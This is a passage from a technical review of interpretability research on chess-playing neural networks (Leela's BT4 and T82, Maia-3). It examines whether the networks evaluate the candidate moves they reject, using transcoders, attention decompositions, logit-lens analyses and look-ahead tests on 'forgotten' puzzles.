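Patching a square's vector replaces everything stored on that square, which may include information about several moves. To find out whether two candidate moves depend on the same information, researchers need to divide the network into smaller parts. Lin and colleagues divided BT4, the newer Leela network that misses the mate on h7, into about half a million *features* and measured how much each one contributes to the probability of a given move. These features describe what BT4 computes in a single pass, whereas Poupart derived features of an older Leela network by contrasting positions from good and bad lines.

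### Splitting the layers into features

BT4 represents more facts about each square than the 1,024 numbers it has for them, so it stores the facts as overlapping patterns, and a single number has no clear meaning. A *transcoder* is a substitute for one feed-forward layer that separates the patterns. It takes the layer's input *x* on one square and computes

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D\,z + b_D$$

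The list *z* has 16,384 entries, one for each feature, and Top-*K* sets all but the 30 largest to zero. Each remaining feature adds its own fixed direction, multiplied by its entry in *z*, to the output *ŷ*. Training brings *ŷ* as close as possible to the original layer's output.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced computations in language models by replacing only the feed-forward layers with transcoders. BT4's developers at Leela Chess Zero suspect that chess transformers rely little on these layers, so Lin and colleagues replaced the attention layers too. They used *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed for language models in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. He and colleagues argue that one attention head often does several unrelated jobs, and that several heads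 may share one job.

A Lorsa layer has thousands of small heads instead of a few large ones. Each reads a single quantity from the other squares and writes in a single direction. Its activation on square *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w\cdot x_j)$$

where *A* with the subscripts *i* and *j* is the attention weight between the two squares, and *w* · *x* is the quantity the head reads from square *j*. The separate terms of the sum show which squares the information came from. Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 of these heads per layer, kept 30 active on each square, and called them features as well.

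The features are easier to interpret than BT4's own neurons. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each unit responded to the same kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73, and neurons 2.05.

To measure a feature's effect on a move *m*, Lin and colleagues subtract the feature from the residual stream on one square and let the original network finish the computation:

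$$\text{Eff}(f,m) = P(m\text{ without }f) - P(m)$$

They do this for all the active features, keep the most influential ones, and link two of them if removing the earlier feature changes the later one's activation by more than 10%. They call the resulting graph a *reasoning pathway*. Each candidate move gets its own graph.

### One position, three candidate moves

Lin and colleagues' main example is the position in which BT4 ranks a pawn capture on g7 above the mating queen capture on h7, with a queen capture on d7 close behind. This failure is unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. The researchers built a graph of 200 features for each of the three moves.

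In the graph for the mate, three Lorsa features in different layers carry information from d3 to h7 about the bishop that protects the queen. Blocking that link in all three lowered the mate's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting each feature twice, a stronger intervention, lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that other features carry the same information, so removing a few has little effect. But subtracting a feature twice reverses it, which may signal that the bishop does not cover h7, so the milder test is better evidence of what these three features contribute.

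The mate also depends on Black being unable to recapture, because Black's knight on g7 blocks its rook on f7 from reaching h7. An early feature that marks squares the rook defends along its rank was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the mate's probability fell to 9.32%, cutting its odds to about a quarter. Several later features on h7 that respond to queen attacks near the king disappeared.

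So the rejected mate's score depends on specific facts about the attack and the defense, not just on a general tendency to score queen captures near a king highly. This doesn't show that BT4 computes what happens after the capture, because a network can detect which pieces defend a square without following a line of play. A mate in one also has no follow-up for the network to represent.

The last intervention suppressed a feature that registers a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. This raised the mate's probability to 90.6%, about the same as taking the pawn off the board, which raised it to 91.7%. The feature is in the first layer, so suppressing it is close to giving BT4 a different board as input.

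Lin and colleagues attribute the change to BT4 overestimating the need to defend. Without the pawn feature, a later feature related to queen exchanges drops by 37%, which they interpret as the network treating its queen on h3 as unprotected and favoring moves by it. To test this, they suppressed the exchange feature directly, again by subtracting it twice. The mate gained only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 from removing the pawn feature. The queen capture on d7 gained 2.03 points, although it had almost vanished when they removed the pawn feature. The drop in the exchange feature therefore explains only a small part of the mate's rise and does not explain the queen capture's fall.

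They also found that a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen shifted from g2 to g7. Copying it to g7 on the original board lowered the pawn capture there from 35.78% to 32.58%, which is in the right direction but again a small part of the total change. Most of the g2 pawn's effect on the three moves remains unexplained.

Their other examples trace moves that BT4 chooses. One is a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used for T82, in which a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook mate on h4. BT4 also has features on h4 that represent the rook's attack, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer passes this information to g6. The look-ahead found in T82 therefore seems to exist in BT4 too, but nobody has traced a similar chain for a move that BT4 rejects.

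### Comparing the graphs of the top two moves

To look for a general pattern, Lin and colleagues took positions from real games and compared the 100 most influential features of BT4's first choice with those of its second choice. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two sets, the overlap is

$$O = \frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}$$

Each set has 100 features, so two sets with an overlap of *O* share 200*O*/(1 + *O*) features. The last column below uses this formula.

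| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident: top two moves at least 80 points apart | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Undecided: at most 20 points apart | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | about 0.3 |

The top two moves share far more features than chance would produce, but most of their features differ. The overlap is highest when both moves use the same piece, as we would expect, since some features describe that piece's square.

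The confident positions are especially interesting because they include moves far behind the first choice. If the first choice leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second can have at most 10%, whereas Cruz's experiments on pairs of lines covered only moves with at least 30%.

Two further measures concern the links between features. The effect of an earlier feature *f* on a later feature *g* is the relative change in *g*'s activation when *f* is removed:

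$$\text{Eff}(f,g) = \frac{a_g\text{ without }f - a_g}{a_g}$$

*Path cohesion* is the average effect over all pairs within one move's set, from an earlier layer to a later one. *Path coupling* is the average over pairs with one feature from each set:

$$C_{oh} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\substack{f,g\in V\\ \ell(f)<\ell(g)}}\text{Eff}(f,g), \qquad C_{up} = \mathbb{E}_{(f,g)\sim V_1\times V_2}\big[\text{Eff}(f,g)\big]$$

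Here ℓ is a feature's layer, |*E*| is the number of pairs, and *f* in the coupling formula is always the earlier feature of a pair. In confident positions, cohesion averaged 67.1% and coupling averaged 1.8%. On average, then, removing a feature from one move's graph has a large effect on the rest of that graph and almost no effect on the other move's graph.

### Features gather on the move's own squares

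Lin and colleagues also measured where on the board the influential features are. For each layer, they added up the absolute effects of the features on every square. If *W* is a square's total, the share that belongs to the move's own two squares is

$$\text{MCR} = \frac{W_{\text{source}} + W_{\text{target}}}{\sum_p W_p}$$

Across 1,000 random positions, this share rose with depth and came close to 1 in the last layer. The entropy of the effects fell towards the later layers. This entropy is ln 64, or about 4.2, if all squares matter equally and ln 2, or about 0.7, if only two squares do.

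The end point follows from the design of the policy head, which computes a move's logit from only these two squares. The gradual approach to that end point is more informative, because the network could have kept the relevant information elsewhere until the final attention layer. But all 1,000 moves were BT4's first choices, so these figures don't show that features for rejected moves gather in the same way.

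The concentration would also make cohesion higher than coupling, even if the network did compare the moves. If a move's features are mostly on its own source and target squares, many pairs of features within a graph are on the same square, where one can affect the other directly. Pairs from different graphs are mostly on different squares, where one feature can affect the other only through attention.

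Positions where both moves start from the same square provide a partial check. The two moves' graphs share that square, so coupling should be clearly higher in these positions if location explains most of the difference. Lin and colleagues report that it was only slightly higher than in positions overall. This favors separate processing, although the moves still have different target squares. A stricter test would compare only pairs of features that are equally far apart on the board.

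### Are the scores built side by side?

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 processes candidate moves in parallel. If so, a runner-up has its own features, which produce its score with little influence from the winning move's features, and the scores interact only in the softmax. Cruz's finding that L12H12 in T82 mostly carries information within each line fits this account. So does the finding by Sandmann and colleagues that T82 often switches away from a correct move in its final feed-forward layer, which handles each square separately and so can't combine information from different squares.

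The evidence that runners-up have features of their own is fairly good for close contenders. In the case study, interventions on features for the bishop and the rook changed the mate's score in ways that make sense in chess. The evidence is weaker for moves far behind. Every legal move has 100 most influential features, even if none has much influence, so such a list is little evidence that a move has its own features. High cohesion in the runner-up's graph would be better evidence, but Lin and colleagues give a single average for the graphs of both moves. They also mainly study moves with a probability above 25%, because the effects on less likely moves are noisier.

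The evidence against a comparison between the two moves is even weaker, because a comparison might need only a few links between features. Two sets of 100 features form 10,000 pairs. An average coupling of 1.8% could mean a tiny effect in every pair, or it could mean that removing one feature eliminates the other in 180 pairs and has no effect in the remaining 9,820. In the second case, the 180 linked pairs could easily include a small circuit that compares the two moves.

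The average may also hide effects in opposite directions. The formula gives a negative number when the removed feature supports another and a positive number when it suppresses another. The published averages are positive, but Lin and colleagues don't explain whether they reversed the sign or used absolute values. If they averaged positive and negative values together, support and suppression between the two graphs would partly cancel.

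A comparison could also involve features outside both lists. A position has 57,600 active features (30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 replaced layers), and the two lists contain at most 200 of them. Leela Chess Zero's developers noticed that about half the heads in one late layer of BT4 attend to the same few squares, which are b2, b4 and a3 in their example. They suggest these squares may store information about the whole board and pass it on. If features on these squares slightly influence many moves, they could help to compare moves without ranking among the top 100 for any of them.

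The features don't capture all of BT4's computation. The replacement layers explain at least 60% of the variance in the original layers' outputs, and the attention replacements are least accurate in the middle of the network. Because the interventions run on the original network, this gap doesn't distort the measured effects, but the analysis would miss any comparison between moves that happens in the uncaptured computation.

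### Signs and probabilities

The overlap figures depend on how Lin and colleagues rank the features. Their algorithm selects features by their "influence" on a move, but they don't specify whether a feature that lowers the move's probability counts. This matters because such features are common. In an appendix, they test ten random features in each of 100 positions and find that about as many suppress BT4's first choice as promote it.

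The choice matters because they measure effects on probabilities, which the softmax ties together. Suppose A is the first choice and B the runner-up, and removing a feature lowers the logit of every move it supports by 0.1. B's probability then changes as follows:

| The feature supports | A 45%, B 45%, others 10% | A 90%, B 3%, others 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | −2.5 points | −0.28 points |
| A and B equally | −0.5 points | −0.02 points |
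| Only A | +2.0 points | +0.28 points |

If the ranking ignores the sign of a feature's effect, a feature that supports only move A counts as about as influential for move B as one that supports only B. The two moves would then share much of their lists even if the network scored them separately. But in confident positions, they share only about 3 features in 100. Lin and colleagues therefore probably kept only features that act in one direction, presumably those that raise the move's probability.

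With that choice, the measure has the opposite bias. Removing a feature that supports both moves equally barely changes B's probability, because A's logit falls along with B's. In the near-tie, the effect on B is about a fifth of the effect of removing a feature that supports only B, and when A is far ahead, it is about a thirteenth. Features that support both moves will therefore often miss B's top 100, especially in confident positions. This could explain at least part of the lower overlap in those positions, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network uses more exclusive features when it is certain.

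A feature that represents A's advantage over B should raise A and lower B. The selection would therefore put it in A's list but not in B's, and the overlap measure would count it as evidence that the moves are independent, even though a comparison needs such features. The measure also would not distinguish this feature from the pawn feature on g2, which pushes the mate and its rivals in opposite directions too.

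Measuring a move's logit against those of unrelated moves, as suggested for Cruz's puzzles, would avoid these problems too. A feature that helps both A and B would then count fully for both, and one that helps only A would not count for B. Keeping the signs would reveal features that help one move and hurt the other.

### How finely to divide the network

Whether two moves use the same parts of a network also depends on how large the parts are. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied whole attention heads in Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves given the player's rating. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the logit of one move changed.

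In positions where the network plays a fork, Litman also measured the best other move and the most probable move that loses a piece. As the rating rose, the best other move's probability fell from about 14% to between 6% and 9%, and the heads that affected its logit were on average 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper, depending on the forking piece. For the losing moves, the heads were 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Attention therefore still affects a move's logit as the network becomes less likely to choose it, even when the move is a blunder.

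Part of this may come from a change common to all moves. A head that raises all logits equally would show up in every measurement without affecting which move is chosen, and Litman doesn't subtract such a change. A common change would also produce the similar shifts seen for good alternatives and blunders.

Litman also found an early head that contributes to different kinds of moves at every rating, while deeper heads become more important for specialized moves such as knight forks. Moves can share a head despite the low overlap in BT4, because one head can carry different information to different squares.

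Lin and colleagues label each feature together with the square it is active on. If they count overlap that way, a feature for "the queen gives check here" on h7 and the same feature on g7 are two separate items. The network could evaluate two moves in exactly the same way on different squares, and they would have no overlap. The low overlap figures therefore don't mean that BT4 has a different method for each move. A common scale for all moves would be easier if the network used the same features everywhere.

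Near-duplicate features lower the measured overlap further. The three bishop features in the case study write in almost the same direction, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where identical directions score 1 and random ones average 0.17. If one move relied on the layer 7 version and its rival on the layer 8 version, the two features would count as unrelated.

### A feature for the winning move

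One feature in BT4's last feed-forward layer marks the target square of the move that BT4 is about to choose. Lin and colleagues found that 99.2% of its activations were on that square, and that it was active there in 78.7% of the cases where this description predicted it would be. The feature may be evidence that BT4 compares moves, although they list it only as an example of an interpretable feature.

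If BT4 scored each move separately, a strong runner-up might also activate such a feature. The 99.2% figure suggests that this rarely happens, as if the network had already identified the top move before the softmax. A simpler explanation would be that the feature responds to any move whose own score passes a high threshold. Most positions have at most one such move, and the feature could be inactive in 21.3% of cases because no move is strong enough.

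Positions where two moves are nearly tied could distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could weaken the runner-up by disturbing something that matters only to that move, then watch the feature on the winner's target square. The feature's activation should stay the same if it responds to a threshold and increase if it depends on a comparison between the moves. Any increase would be visible before the softmax is applied.

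## Do poor moves receive a score in the middle layers?

Lin and colleagues mostly traced moves that BT4 ranked near the top. The logit lens also covers lower-ranked moves, because it produces a probability for every legal move after every layer. If T82 gives a poor move a high probability after one layer and a lower one after a later layer, the drop should appear in these probabilities.

### Adapting the lens to Leela

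In most language models, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream and adds its result to the original. A researcher can stop after any layer, apply the final rescaling and read the output. T82 rescales the stream itself, twice per layer. If *h* is a square's vector, one layer computes

$$h' = \text{Norm}(\alpha h + \text{Attention}), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \text{Norm}(\alpha h' + \text{FeedForward}(h'))$$

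with α ≈ 2.34. Norm subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The vector has gone through 30 of these steps by the end, and the policy head learned to read it in that form.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) therefore keep these steps when they set the later attention and feed-forward outputs to zero in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the first version of their study of T82. The factor α then has no effect, because it multiplies the vector and its standard deviation equally. The remaining parts of the later layers mainly reweight the 768 numbers. The team also removes the later biases, although keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

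A common alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output. It would work poorly for studying rejected moves, because the training penalises every disagreement between a middle layer and the output, including the ones we want to see.

The later attention layers contribute nothing, so no more information can reach a move's source and target squares. The lens therefore shows only what those two squares already hold and misses anything important about the move that the network may have stored elsewhere.

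### A mate in two, layer by layer

One puzzle in the study resembles the g6 puzzle with the colours reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3 with check, White's h-pawn takes it, and a black rook mates on h6. Black has 38 legal moves. The table shows the favourite at selected points, with T82's layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| Read after | Favourite | Its probability | Knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
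| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Layer 0 | Queen takes e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Layer 4 | Queen takes b2 | 27.6% | 0.4% |
| Layer 5 | Rook takes e5 | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| Layer 11 | Knight to g3 | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Output | Knight to g3 | 87.6% | 87.6% |

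The top-ranked moves are queen moves at first, then captures, then checks and a rook move. The knight sacrifice ranks first from layer 6 to layer 8 and again after layers 11 and 13, but it is clearly ahead only at the output. Since a Lichess puzzle has only one good move, every other top-ranked move in the table is a mistake.

Sandmann and colleagues note that the queen check on g1 loses the queen for nothing, and they attribute its 49% to a learned rule that queen checks tend to matter. After the same layer, the lens gives a quiet pawn move to a5 0.02%. The lens therefore gives a poor move a high number, but in this case the number seems to measure how forcing the move looks.

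The check's probability then drops from 47.2% after layer 10 to 2.7% after layer 12. The softmax alone can't explain this, because the king's move to h8 rises from 0.32% to 0.48% over the same two layers, so the check's logit falls by about 3.3 relative to the king move's. The queen's capture on f4 falls even further, but its retreats to d7 and d8 hardly change, so the network hasn't lowered every queen move. We would expect this if layers 11 and 12 detected that certain queen moves fail. But this is only one position, and a general rule that discounts risky queen moves could produce the same drop.

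The rook's 51.7% after layer 12 may reflect the importance of the h6 square rather than a rating of the move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook on h6 would pin White's h-pawn and threaten the king. But the knight's move to h6 also rises after layer 12, to 9.2%, and the pawn's move to h6 reaches 14.7% one layer later. A knight or pawn on h6 would occupy the square that the rook needs for the mate. The pawn move would give Black's king an escape square, but other pawn moves that do so stay below 1.3%. All moves to h6 share that square's target vector, and the rook lands on h6 on the 3rd move of the winning line. The square's importance for that line probably appears in the lens output as a preference for moving there at once.

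At the output, almost all differences between the poor moves disappear. Of the 37 rejected moves, 34 end between 0.20% and 0.39%. The check that loses the queen gets 0.28%, and the pawn move to a5 gets 0.23%. In a second puzzle, 28 of the 32 legal moves end between 0.25% and 0.34%. Such similar low values are plausible for a network that learned from searches with random noise, and they provide very little information about how bad these moves are.

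### Strength, certainty and order

Sandmann and colleagues tested the move lists from the input, every layer and the full network in a tournament. Each pair played 400 games, and each player always chose the top move on its list. The input reached a rating of 351. Layers 5 to 10 were rated between 993 and 1,082, so layers 6 to 10 added fewer than 100 points. Layer 12 reached 1,356, layer 13 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

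In a second tournament, the players drew their moves at random according to the probabilities, so the results depended more on the moves below the first choice. The full network gained only 491 points over layer 11, compared with 1,151 in the first tournament. The last layers improve the first choice much more than they reduce the chance of drawing a blunder from further down the list. Even small probabilities on individual poor moves add up. In the mate in two, the output gives rejected moves a total of about 12%, so a player who drew from it would choose one of them about once in eight tries.

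The *entropy* of a list, −∑ *p* ln *p*, is low if a few moves have most of the probability and high if many moves share it. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the median entropy stayed nearly constant from layer to layer. A middle layer's list is therefore typically about as concentrated as the output, though often on other moves, and T82 doesn't usually narrow its choice gradually.

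They compared the order of the moves with *Kendall's τ*, which takes every pair of moves and computes

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was negative between the early layers and the output, which means the early layers ranked most pairs of moves in the opposite order to the output. The correlation stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. In GPT-2, a family of language models, it rises almost in a straight line.

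τ measures how closely a layer's ranking agrees with the output's ranking, not with the moves' actual merit. A low τ therefore doesn't show that the middle layers lack information about the merits of poor moves. With 38 legal moves there are 703 pairs, and 666 of them contain two rejected moves. If the output gives both moves in such a pair a probability of about 0.3%, their order there means little. A middle layer could rank the rejected moves perfectly by merit and still get a τ near zero. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the moves that reach the top five in at least one layer, and got nearly the same result. Noise among very poor moves is therefore unlikely to explain the low correlation, but this test doesn't compare the rankings with the moves' actual merit either.

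### Numbers without analysis

The policy head produces a number for every move, whatever the vectors for the move's two squares contain. That number can depend on very little, as the input row of the table shows. No information passes between squares before the first attention layer, so the logit for the queen's move to f2 depends only on what stands or recently stood on its two squares, plus general facts such as castling rights. It can't depend on whether a white piece guards f2, yet the move ranks first in that row, at 24%.

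The lens can also miss information because, as Litman points out, it detects only what lies in the directions the policy head reads. A middle layer might record "this move loses a rook" in some other direction, and later layers might then convert this information into a lower logit. The move would look attractive through the lens even though the network had already recorded the loss of the rook.

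To show that the network has evaluated the moves it rejects, the numbers from a middle layer would have to change with the merits of those moves. A high or low number alone is therefore not evidence that the network has evaluated a move.

### A head that lowers pointless moves

Maia-3, which imitates human players of a chosen rating, provides some evidence of this kind. In *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (2026), Litman applied the logit lens to 500 positions in which a knight can attack the king and queen at once. The version tested has 5 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. The fork's logit most often crossed a threshold of 2.5 right after the attention step of layer 5. The big improvement in T82 also comes late, at a layer whose attention brings in information from other squares.

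Litman's later work on a larger Maia-3 used a different threshold, 75% of the fork's final logit. As the chosen rating rose, the fork crossed this threshold in a later layer. Litman avoided using the fork's rank because a move can climb the ranking just because the network has lowered the logits of other moves. These lens measurements follow only good moves, so we can't tell from them what happens to poor ones.

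The more relevant result comes from *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), in which Litman ablated head 5 in layer 5 of the small Maia-3 and measured how the logits of different knight moves changed. Here, a quiet move creates no new attack, and an attacking move creates one that the opponent has to answer.

| Knight move | Change in logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Good and quiet | −0.30 |
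| Good and attacking | −0.67 |
| Bad and quiet | +0.78 |
| Bad and attacking | +0.27 |

The head raises the logits of good knight moves and lowers those of bad ones, so it can't just be shifting all knight moves by the same amount. For bad quiet moves, the drop cuts their odds against an unaffected move by more than half.

The definition of "bad" weakens this result. Litman counted a move as bad if Maia-3 itself ranked it far down the list and gave it a probability of at most 2%. Even a head that raised and lowered moves at random would appear to suppress bad moves, because the moves it lowered would be more likely to end up far down the list. This could account for part of the +0.78, though it doesn't obviously explain why quiet moves are affected so much more than attacking ones.

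Another of Litman's tests largely avoids the problem because it selects moves by what they attack. It covers knight moves that attack a piece without posing a real threat, for instance because the piece is protected or can move away. Removing the head raised the logit by 0.56 when the target was a queen and by 0.13 when it was a rook. It made almost no difference for a bishop and lowered the logit by 0.11 for a pawn. In one position where the attack on the queen was useful, removing the head lowered the logit by 1.13.

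A middle layer of Maia-3 thus seems to adjust the number it gives a knight move according to whether the move's threat is real, including when it is not. This scores poor moves only in a limited sense, because it covers one type of piece and depends on facts visible on the current board, without following a line of play. Maia-3 also learned to predict what people play, so the head may lower the numbers for pointless moves because strong players rarely make them.

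### A probe for the worth of unplayed moves

A more direct test would check whether T82's activations contain the value of each move it doesn't play. The experimenter would run the network once on the starting position, have a strong engine evaluate every legal move by search, and train a probe to predict these evaluations from the activations. A public dataset already contains about 15 billion engine evaluations.

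The probe that Jenner and colleagues used to find the 3rd move could be adapted for this. For a move from square *s* to square *t*, it might compute

$$\hat q_{s\to t} = h_s^{\top}U^{\top}V h_t + a^{\top}h_s + b^{\top}h_t + c$$

where *U* and *V* again compress the vectors, and *a*, *b* and *c* are also learned. The probe should stay this simple. The board determines the value of every move, and the activations contain the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the values without any help from Leela.

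If the probe predicted raw evaluations, it could do well just by recognising who is winning, since most moves are good in a won position and bad in a lost one. It should instead predict the difference between a move's value and the average value of the rejected moves in the same position. The move Leela chooses should be left out of the score.

The result would need at least three controls:

- **Material and simple tactics.** A second predictor gets only facts such as which piece moves, what it captures, and whether the target square is guarded. Losing a queen to a pawn is easy to predict from these.
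- **The final logit.** Since the logits already contain some information about value, the activations have to improve on a prediction that includes the logit.
- **An untrained network.** The same probe, trained on a copy of T82 with random weights, shows how much it can extract from the board alone.

Suppose three quiet moves would give the player expected scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the output gives each a probability of 0.3%. Neither material nor the final logit separates them. If the probe reliably put the third move last in such cases, and failed to do so on the untrained network, T82 would hold information about how bad the third move is that its output doesn't show.

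Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to put the controls and the probe on one scale. Let *R*² be the share of the variation that a predictor explains. The *floor* is the *R*² of the simple facts, and the *ceiling* is the best *R*² achievable from the full input. The probe's score then becomes

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

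With a ceiling of 0.75, a probe score of 0.60 gives *U* = 0.50 if the floor is 0.45, but only 0.12 if the floor is 0.58. When Garg applied floors of this kind to four well-known studies of language models, some of their claims held up, while the input text largely explained others. In chess the theoretical ceiling is 1, because the position determines every value. Training a network of T82's size to predict the values directly could provide a practical ceiling. If that network did poorly, the ceiling would be too low and *U* too high.

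### The nearest published experiments

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test for Leela or AlphaZero. In related work, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connected a language model to the activations of BT5, the newer Leela network, and trained the language model to name the best move and say why others are worse. BT5 stayed unchanged. But the language model was first trained to answer questions about positions up to eight moves ahead, and then on explanations that combined analyses of the positions after several candidate moves. It may therefore have learned to evaluate the alternatives itself, using BT5's activations mainly as a good description of the board.

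*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a negative result from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The paper trained a probe to predict the network's overall value estimate from each square of the grid, then looked for the values of different plans in the resulting maps and found no such pattern. This is weak evidence that those values are absent, because the maps were checked only by eye and the probe's training target was a single value for the whole position.

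The study with the closest method is *Represented but Not Used*, in which Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a 5-by-5 grid with hidden obstacles, step by step. They trained a linear probe to predict how far from the goal each of the four possible moves would leave the model, given what it had seen so far. The probe did well even where the model had to take a detour and straight-line distance was misleading. In 34% to 58% of the situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move and the probe failed to identify it.

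So a network can hold usable information about the value of an action it rejects. The comparison with chess is loose, since a small grid has only four moves and a short calculation gives their values. Luo and colleagues also found that a linear probe can read the map itself very accurately from the models' activations. The probe for move values may therefore succeed partly by combining facts about the map, without the model having evaluated the moves.

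Their interventions point to the same difficulty. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had small, inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A direction learned from how activations change with the actions' values affected those choices more reliably, especially in later layers. A successful probe on T82 would need a similar follow-up to test whether raising the apparent value of one rejected move in the activations also raises its logit relative to those of unrelated moves.

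## Can Leela find the right move and then reject it?

In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, Black can force mate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The logit lens shows a probability of 88.3% for this capture after layer 12 of T82. The probability drops to 30.6% after layer 13 and to 5.8% at the output, where T82 instead selects a queen retreat to c8. Stockfish rates Black as worse by nearly five pawns after the retreat.

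Sandmann and colleagues call a position a *forgotten puzzle* if the correct first move ranks first after some middle layer but not at the output. In these puzzles, T82 rejects a move whose best continuation is known, so researchers can apply the look-ahead tests to that move. Earlier work used these tests only on chosen moves.

### 8,648 forgotten puzzles

The team took the Lichess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had used and applied almost the same filters. A weak network had to miss the first move but find the opponent's reply. The team also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% after the earlier moves had been played, so T82 can play the rest of the line if someone else makes the first move. These conditions left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solves.

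The filters select hard tactical positions, so this ratio overstates how common forgetting is. T82 solves 88.6% of a broader set of 10,000 puzzles. Later results on the same set imply that T82 forgets the solution in about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures and that no layer solves the other 690.

The winning line includes a sacrifice in 87.3% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The team counts a sacrifice whenever the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. The first move is a check in 76.9% of the puzzles and a capture in 77.9%. The line ends in mate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two. T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. The filters account for some of this, since they also led to many sacrifices in the earlier look-ahead puzzles. But in the broader set, sacrifices are also more common in the forgotten puzzles (57%) than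 in the solved ones (26%).

The team also applied the lens to four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations and found forgotten puzzles in all of them. They ran the remaining experiments only on T82.

The right move can rank first in a middle layer even if the network hasn't found the win. In the f1 puzzle, the queen's capture already leads after layer 0, with 45.7%. That is too early for much look-ahead, and T82's early layers favor captures in general. More than three quarters of the solutions are captures, so a middle layer could often rank the right move first just because it is a capture.

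After layer 11, the capture on f1 is 2.6 times as probable as a losing queen capture on h2. After layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12, it is 27 times as probable. This suggests that look-ahead separated the two captures, but one position isn't enough to establish that.

### Testing look-ahead on the rejected move

The team repeated all three of the original tests, changing one criterion for activation patching. The original study used altered boards that pushed the correct move's probability below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles it is often below 10% already, so the team instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They found suitable altered boards for 7,460 puzzles, and 5,597 remained after they excluded those in which the altered square or a later move's target square coincided with another square of interest.

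Patching showed the same sequence as in solved puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the effect faded after layer 11, as the information reached the 1st move's target square. In 85.9% of the puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square hurt the correct move more than 95% of patches on random squares did, which was the team's criterion for look-ahead.

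The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves it less room to fall. Log odds have no lower limit in principle, but T82 rarely gives any legal move much less than 0.2%. A move at 5.8% can fall by about 3.4 in log odds before it reaches that level, while a move at 80% can fall by 7.6.

The second test cut the attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square. This weight had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles. In more than 10% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting it lowered the correct move's log odds by over 1.5, similar to its effect in solved puzzles.

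A further experiment tested whether the correct move ranked first only by luck. The team selected 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They then cut various links and checked whether the move still ranked first at that layer.

| Attention weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
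| Link from 3rd to 1st move in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The strongest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The correct move's lead at this layer is often narrow, with a median probability of 39%, so even unrelated damage to the network sometimes knocks it out of first place. Cutting the look-ahead links does so several times as often. So in a large minority of these puzzles, the correct move led because of information about its follow-up. The true share may be higher, because the information can also travel through other heads.

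For the third test, the team trained probes to identify the 3rd move. They gave the probes the target square of the correct first move, not of the move T82 plays. The probes were up to 79% accurate on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably reflects the positions themselves.

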